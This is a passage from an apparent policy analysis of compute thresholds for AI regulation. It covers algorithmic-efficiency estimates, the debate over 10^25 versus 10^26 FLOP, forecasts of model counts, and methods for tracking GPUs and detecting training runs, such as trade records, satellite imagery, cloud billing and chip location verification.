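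### Capability and harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that is better at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes any failure more serious.

Both reasons are plausible, but there is nothing like a scaling law for either. Harm depends on who can use the model, what tools and safeguards it has, and how well society can defend itself. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that develops AI models, contrasts compute with thresholds in medicine and aviation, such as the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk. In those fields, researchers have good evidence of a direct relationship between the quantity and the harm. Two AI developers could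 use the same amount of compute and produce models with very different risks if only one filtered dangerous material out of the training data and trained its model to refuse dangerous requests.

A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model below it or raise a false alarm about a harmless model above it. How much each error matters depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

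Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, when the American executive order was in force and the European law was new. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but argue that regulators have no better way to decide, early and cheaply, which models deserve a closer look.

Part of the case for compute thresholds is practical. Compute can be measured early and checked by outsiders, and because it tracks cost, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Measures more closely tied to risk are harder to use. Regulators can't test capabilities until there is a model, and nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods, would be more accurate, but regulators would have to measure the improvement.

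Under this proposal, the threshold would be used to make sure that regulators know about potentially risky models and that companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Test results, not compute, would then determine which long-term safeguards a developer needs. A law could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. A false alarm would mean some paperwork and testing for a developer, while a miss might leave a dangerous model with no outside scrutiny. This favors a fairly low threshold, as long as the duties it triggers are light.

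Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the same year, argues that without some initial filter, a government that wanted to test models for dangerous capabilities would have to test all of them. Many startups could not afford that, though large companies could. The article limits its defense of compute thresholds to capabilities that no model yet has but the next generation might. It predicted that these would appear first in the models with the most compute, because the leading language models had consistently used the most. It does not recommend compute thresholds for problems such as racial bias or fake sexual images, which much smaller models can cause.

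### Small models that beat larger ones

In the best-known objection, Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. The Cohere primer, which draws on Hooker's essay, lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute: removing duplicates from the training data, fine-tuning on instructions, giving the model tools, and inventing better designs. It also cites research in which some abilities got worse as training compute increased.

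The primer's most striking evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, and Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six (C = 6 × P × D) gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's argument, though less dramatically than the 22-fold difference in parameters.

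Both models were also below the European threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to filter for the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. A threshold can do that even if it ranks some weaker models incorrectly. This was a good answer in 2024, because no small model had overtaken the leading ones. It becomes less convincing if frontier models start to fall below the threshold.

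### How quickly a threshold ages

Policy writer Dean Ball explained in April 2024 why that was likely to happen. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank gets bigger. Banks generally want to grow, so they accept crossing such thresholds. But compute is an expense that AI developers would try to reduce anyway, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so.

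The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that costs C today will then cost

C / g^t

after t years. With g = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It reaches 10^25 after 1 / log₁₀(3), or about 2.1 years. In hardware terms, the 32,500 H100s that a developer needs for a 90-day run shrink to about 3,250, with no improvement in the chips.

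Estimates of g vary widely. Older studies cluster around 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three of them and finds that the compute needed for a given result halved every six to eight months, which makes g about 3 to 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

Newer estimates that use capability scores tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The highest central estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute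 (MIRI), which published the treaty draft with the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum compute used to reach each capability level fell. The weighted average is a factor of 60 a year, and the median is 16.

| g | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | H100s needed after two years, for a 90-day run that takes 32,500 now |
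|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3.3 years | 8,100 |
| 3 | Older studies | 2.1 years | 3,600 |
| 6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 1.3 years | 900 |
| 10 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1 year | 325 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 130 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 9 |

The last row is hard to believe as a long-term forecast, because it implies that nine GPUs could soon do the work of 32,500. MIRI's weights are subjective, and its compute figures are outsiders' estimates. If those estimates are too high for the first model to reach each level, the later fall in compute will look steeper than it was. But even the better-supported range of 3 to 10 times a year means that, in one to two years, developers could match a model trained at a fixed threshold with a tenth of the compute.

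Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The older studies mostly track loss, so they leave out gains from reinforcement learning. The capability-based estimates include those gains, as well as gains from training a new model to imitate an older and larger one. All of these gains affect how soon dangerous abilities will be available below the compute threshold, so regulators have a reason to take the higher estimates seriously despite their flaws.

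Developers also can't get the full benefit of every improvement in every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. This gives some reassurance about hobbyists with a few chips, but much less about a company training a model with just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large gets most of the benefit.

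Heim and Koessler acknowledge the problem but expect the decline to be gradual, so regulators can adjust. They add that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should go up or down. Better methods are a reason to lower it. But as compute gets cheaper, more small companies will cross any given threshold, and regulators should raise it if experience shows that models just above it are harmless.

The largest training runs are growing too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that they have grown about fivefold a year. If new dangers appear first in those runs, a fixed threshold will still catch them at that point, and its aging will affect only later imitators. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would give regulators about two years at g = 3, or one year at g = 10, before others could match it with 10^26 FLOP. They could use that time to find out what the model can do and prepare for its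 spread. This argument holds only if the first model with a dangerous ability is well above the threshold.

### Distillation and extra compute at inference

Distillation shortens that period, because a small "student" model can keep much of its parent's ability. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

not counting the work of generating the text. That is under a third of the European threshold, whatever the parent model cost.

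Oversight of the parent model can cover the student when the same company makes both, or when both developers answer to the same regulator. If the parent was above the threshold, that regulator should already know about it and have its test results. This approach fails when a company collects answers from a foreign rival's model, or when the parent is freely available and someone with no ties to its developer trains the student. It also doesn't help a regulator who is watching GPU purchases, because the student's developer may never have needed a large cluster.

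Developers can also get better results by spending more compute each time they use a model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software once in 50 attempts, and that a simple program can check whether an attack worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 will succeed is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

Users can make a model's unreliable ability nearly certain by using more compute at inference, without changing its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference compute. Ansari didn't measure this effect, but reasoning models clearly show that extra inference compute can improve capabilities. The paper also finds that the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order place no obligations on inference.

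Transformer suggests that regulators could also count inference compute. A training threshold can't easily include it, because the developer doesn't know in advance how much compute each customer will use. Capacity thresholds are better suited to this because they count chips. Two hundred attempts take 200 times as much compute as one, so doing this for thousands of targets requires many GPUs, which a chip count would include, though a single important target might require very few.

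Inference is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a set of tests has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $200 today would cost little more than $1 in two years. This figure is about running models, so it shouldn't go into the formula for g, but it means a small cluster will be able to do more with an existing model each year. Chip counts will not fully reflect this change. Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its total computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

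Ansari still regards training thresholds as useful for initial screening. A regulator who relies on them alone would miss what people do with a model after training.

### Small biological models

Some models may be dangerous because of what they specialize in. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences, for example, might help someone design a harmful virus even if it can't hold a conversation. These biological models need far less compute than general-purpose ones, which is why the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them.

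On the same assumptions as before, about 33 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days. No practical system for monitoring large clusters would detect them. A regulator could require developers to report such runs, but it would have to learn what data the developers were using, which a chip count can't show. Heim and Koessler expect other laws, aimed at specific uses, to cover part of the risk, and they don't claim that a general compute threshold can handle this problem.

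Counting GPUs is close to useless as a warning about specialized biological models, but it is still somewhat useful for general-purpose models that can write software, plan and explain biology.

### Anthropic's disclosure

How well compute predicts dangerous capabilities became a political question in late 2026. On December 4, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account. McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum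 LessWrong.

AI companies usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish said that releasing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but doesn't have their data. Although one company's figures can't represent the whole industry, they show that a developer can reach the frontier without crossing 10^26. This bears on Transformer's defense of thresholds, which assumed that the leading models would be the ones with the most compute.

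The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He thinks the models below 10^26 probably include several versions of Opus, the next tier down. If so, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's most powerful models but misses some that are nearly as good.

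Outside estimates of training compute are also uncertain. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut the hardware estimate to about 25,000. A regulator who relied on estimates like his earlier one would have believed that these models were well above the American threshold.

backslashN saw the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller and less visible clusters may be enough. Nesov was less pessimistic. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, so a new developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. A cluster big enough for that would be difficult to hide. Both of Nesov's inputs are guesses, and by the aging formula the number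 of chips will keep falling.

### 10^25 or 10^26?

McCandlish argued from the figures that a 10^26 threshold used alone could miss highly capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms.

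David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had attacked the lower figure a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times too low for a rule about the frontier. He said it would burden smaller firms and independent developers, who can't afford compliance as easily as Anthropic can. He seems to suspect that Anthropic, a rich company, is asking for rules that will hurt its competitors.

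Anthropic's disclosure weakens the first part of this argument. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would cover more Claude models. A commercial motive is still possible, but this makes it less plausible.

Sacks's point about cost is stronger, at least for the future. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, renting the chips alone would cost $14 million, which is more than an independent developer is likely to spend but affordable for a well-funded startup. The price will fall as chips improve, and Heim and Koessler gave this as a reason to raise thresholds over time. Anthropic's proposal would limit the problem by applying only to large developers, though if it defines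 "large" by revenue, it would share the weakness of California's test.

On the evidence about capability, 10^25 is the better first filter in late 2026. The higher threshold has begun to miss models near the frontier, and it will miss more as methods improve. The lower threshold produces more false alarms, and how many more depends on how many models cross it.

### How many models cross each line

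Kumar and Manning forecast those numbers in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected the total compute available for AI, assuming it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and estimated the share that would go into training models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. All their ranges are 90% intervals.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | Range |
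|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These are running totals of released models, and the authors expect each year to add more than the one before. The lower threshold would cover about twice as many models as the higher one by the end of 2028, down from fifteen times as many in April 2025. Fewer companies than models would be covered, because a large developer releases several models. Some of the models would also fall outside a particular law, for example if their developers offered them only in China.

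Current counts are only a weak test of the forecast. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. That matches the forecast's starting point but is from only two months later, so it is little evidence of growth since then. Any newer count would rely on outside estimates for companies that keep their compute secret, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such estimates can put models on the wrong side of 10^26. The disclosure also suggests that the forecast for 10^26 may be too high, because Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing their compute as they did before 2024. A company that finds it can reach the frontier with less compute may train more models below 10^26.

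Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for a steady workload, and the rules would not start to cover small companies as compute got cheaper. But at Sacks's figure of around 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs, the threshold would now be 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. The threshold would rise further as the largest runs grew, even as better methods let smaller runs produce the same capabilities.

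## How can a regulator learn who has large numbers of GPUs?

A regulator can already find many of the largest clusters, because they fill huge buildings and use as much power as a city. It is harder to find out who uses them, or to find clusters of fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For both, a regulator needs records from chip sellers and cloud companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

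The simplest approach is to require owners to report their chips, as the 2023 executive order did for very large clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require reports and check them against supply-chain records, inspections and satellite images. Different evidence is available at each stage of a chip's life, from the factory to the customer who runs a job on it.

### From the factory to the buyer

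A regulator could learn how many AI chips exist from the records of the few companies that make them and their memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. A registry that gave every chip a unique identifier would then let the regulator follow each one to the data center that installs it.

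But the name on a factory order can be false. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

Chips are harder to trace after they leave the factory. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* BIS, the American export-control agency, looks for diverted chips using trade and license data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers overseas.

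Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal possible chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The customs records don't identify the final buyers or prove that the servers held restricted chips. Corporate records can help identify some buyers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used them to map the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

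The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the low figure would be enough for about nine clusters of 32,500 H100s, the size that can reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop it alone.

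Public information is better at identifying legal owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A regulator with the power to demand sales records could presumably trace more chips, and could cover domestic buyers, who don't appear in export data.

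### Finding the building

Large clusters leave evidence in public records before they open. In the United States, developers generally need building, water and air-quality permits. The air-quality permits cover backup diesel generators, so they often list how many there are and the power of each. Grid operators also announce large new connections.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine these records with satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. For example, news reports placed some new Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but gave no address. Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data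 center in Indiana.

Satellite monitoring has modest costs by government standards. Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are free and frequent enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel to count the fans on a cooling unit. They also need to know how to interpret the images, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method gives little detail on this.

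Epoch's database covered 13 American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, it covered 96 sites and an estimated 46% of capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and warns that it may be missing many below 100 megawatts (MW). A government could search more thoroughly and demand the documents that Epoch has to find.

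### From cooling towers to chips

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how Epoch turns an image into a number of chips. Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch's formula is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

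A satellite image of one Omaha building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates from the fans that the towers have a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling. The two figures are very close, but Epoch could check its model against a known cooling capacity in only two cases.

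The building's IT power must be below 210.5 MW. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total peak power is 1.2 times its IT power, and that cooling capacity lies between the two. That puts the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW for the whole site.

The next step is to convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

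For Google's chips, Epoch sets the overhead at 1.74, so each watt used by a chip requires another 0.74 watts for the rest of the server and the network. Dividing 237 MW by 1.74 leaves about 136 MW for the chips. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch infers the types from its estimates of what Google owned when each part of the site opened. It concludes that Omaha has four types of Google's own AI chips, together equivalent to about 199,000 H100s.

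Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that gives a range of about 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents, before allowing for mistakes about the type of chip. This is precise enough for many purposes, since even the low figure is more than four times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires.

Getting the chips wrong can matter more than getting the power wrong, as Epoch's figures for other sites show:

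| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has the most power of any site that Epoch AI covers, but Colossus 2 has more computing capacity. An analyst who estimated Horinger's capacity from its power, using Omaha's ratio of capacity to power, would get 143,000 H100-equivalents. That is 76% above the figure in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

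The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time at a single site. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha's power will rise by two-thirds, to 395 MW, while its computing capacity grows 4.5-fold, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator who watched only the power supply would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

### How small a cluster can outsiders find?

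In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory examine when this kind of monitoring would stop working. They sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into three tasks: keeping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored data centers, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They then considered whether each task would become impossible as the compute threshold fell.

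They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail. Inspectors can monitor a known data center of any size and, as a last resort, shut it down. Officials can track new chips from the handful of factories that make them. But the smaller a hidden cluster is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more buildings inspectors have to rule out.

| Cluster size | Power | What an outside observer would see |
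|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container |

Electricity records have the same weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night, just as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. Millions of other American businesses use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data center.

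The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

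Even without concealment, satellites could miss a training run that crosses the European threshold, because a developer can reach it in 90 days with only about 3,250 H100s. Satellites are better suited to the American threshold, which takes ten times as many. But the detection limit depends on a site's power and heat, so satellites will catch fewer training runs as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months.

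Koopmanschap and Barten may be too optimistic about tracking new chips. They consider technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles, and they assume governments carry out the tracking successfully. The smuggling estimates show that export controls, at least, have fallen far short of that.

### Owning and renting

Even a perfect list of owners wouldn't show a regulator who was training which model. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, but Epoch names it after both Amazon and Anthropic. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. A registry of owners would list Amazon and Oracle, but the AI laws place their duties on developers. Epoch often can't tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because the contracts for using these sites are secret.

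Renting also means that chips and their user can be in different countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Sales records would show a Singaporean buyer. The November 2026 remote-access rule addresses this gap.

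The cloud company that rents out the chips is best placed to identify the user. To bill accurately, it already records which chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore rates these records as usable now. They can cover even a customer who rents a single chip, but they leave out developers that own their hardware.

The customer named on a bill may still be a shell company. "Know-your-customer" rules, which banks already follow, would make cloud companies check who owns and runs a customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for. The 2023 executive order directed American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such rules, the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use the compute they rent.

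It is difficult to add up a customer's total use if the customer rents from several providers. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 1,200 H100s at one cloud company, generates synthetic data on 1,200 at a second and does reinforcement learning on 1,200 at a third. If each job lasts 90 days at 40% utilization, each company sees about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, even though the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is just above it.

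To notice this, someone has to combine the three companies' records. All three would need to identify the customer, including any subsidiaries, in the same way and record chip-hours by type of chip. Each could send its totals to the regulator without showing its records to the others. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about seven million H100-hours to reach, a warning at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million. The regulator would then ask the customer whether the hours went into one model or many.

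### Telling training from other work

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, separates what chips are doing from where they are and who uses them. Cloud companies can often tell what chips are doing without reading a customer's code, because training produces distinctive patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data came from cooperative settings.

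A regulator might also be able to detect AI training with a power meter outside the computer hall. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one that October. In a simulated data center, with a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so out of every 1,000 observations of a cluster that was only running finished models, about ten would look like training. The method has not yet been shown to work in real buildings, and the regulator must already know where the building is to use it.

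### Asking the chips

A chip could also report its own location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a system of "landmark" servers in data centers around the world. A landmark sends the chip a signal, the chip replies, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

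300,000 km × t ÷ 2.

A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Signals travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is shorter, and replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. The method can check a single chip, but it locates the chip only to within a region. GPS would be more precise in the open air, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals can't reliably get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

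IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, more cautiously describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based tracking in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results, and they warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of signal-based tracking. They expect it to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

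The technology is close to use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to verify chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

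Location checks alone would not show how many GPUs anyone has. IAPS suggests combining them with a central registry, so that officials know which chips should be where. The current proposals also concern exports, so they would do little to reveal a large cluster that an American company builds in the United States.

A more ambitious idea is for each chip to count its own operations, which would measure training compute almost directly. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure enough for a regulator to rely on. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The circuits would therefore take up little space, but engineers still have to build a working version and show that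 it resists tampering.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, covers 20 hardware-related mechanisms for monitoring compute, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules. Ansari gives each mechanism one or more of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on published research, not new tests, and used the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

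The table combines these ratings with the evidence on size, error and cost.

| Method | Smallest cluster it can detect | Main source of error | Cost | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | One shipment | Resale and false buyers | Low; companies and customs offices already keep them | Deployable for trade data; near-term for a chip registry |
| Satellite images and permits | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Type of chip; unknown user | Free to moderate, plus analysts' time | Not rated separately |
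| Electricity use | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, if other evidence supports it | Other industries with steady loads | Low; utilities already meter it | Deployable for rough detection |
| Cloud billing records | One rented chip | Customers with several providers | Low; providers already keep them | Deployable; near-term for identity checks |
| Physical inspections | Any site that inspectors know about | Changes between visits | High in staff time | Deployable |
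| Location signals | One connected chip | Gives a region, not a user | Under $1 million in IAPS's estimate; more in CSET's view | Near-term for software |
| Operation counters on chips | One chip | Unknown without a prototype | Years of development | Requires R&D |

Ansari's main finding is that current methods suit a government regulating companies within its own borders, while the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. A domestic regulator can demand billing records and punish a company that falsifies them. Rival governments have less reason to trust each other's records, so they would want evidence from the hardware.

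That evidence may come late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. Even on the faster schedule, a project begun in April 2026 would finish in late 2031. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of the project would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the end.

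### Privacy, trade secrets and control

Companies have reasons to object to sharing this information. Competitors can infer something about a developer's plans from the size of its cluster. Cloud companies' records cover their customers' business as well as their own. Ansari adds that sharing these records across borders could conflict with privacy law, particularly the European Union's rules on sending personal data to the United States.

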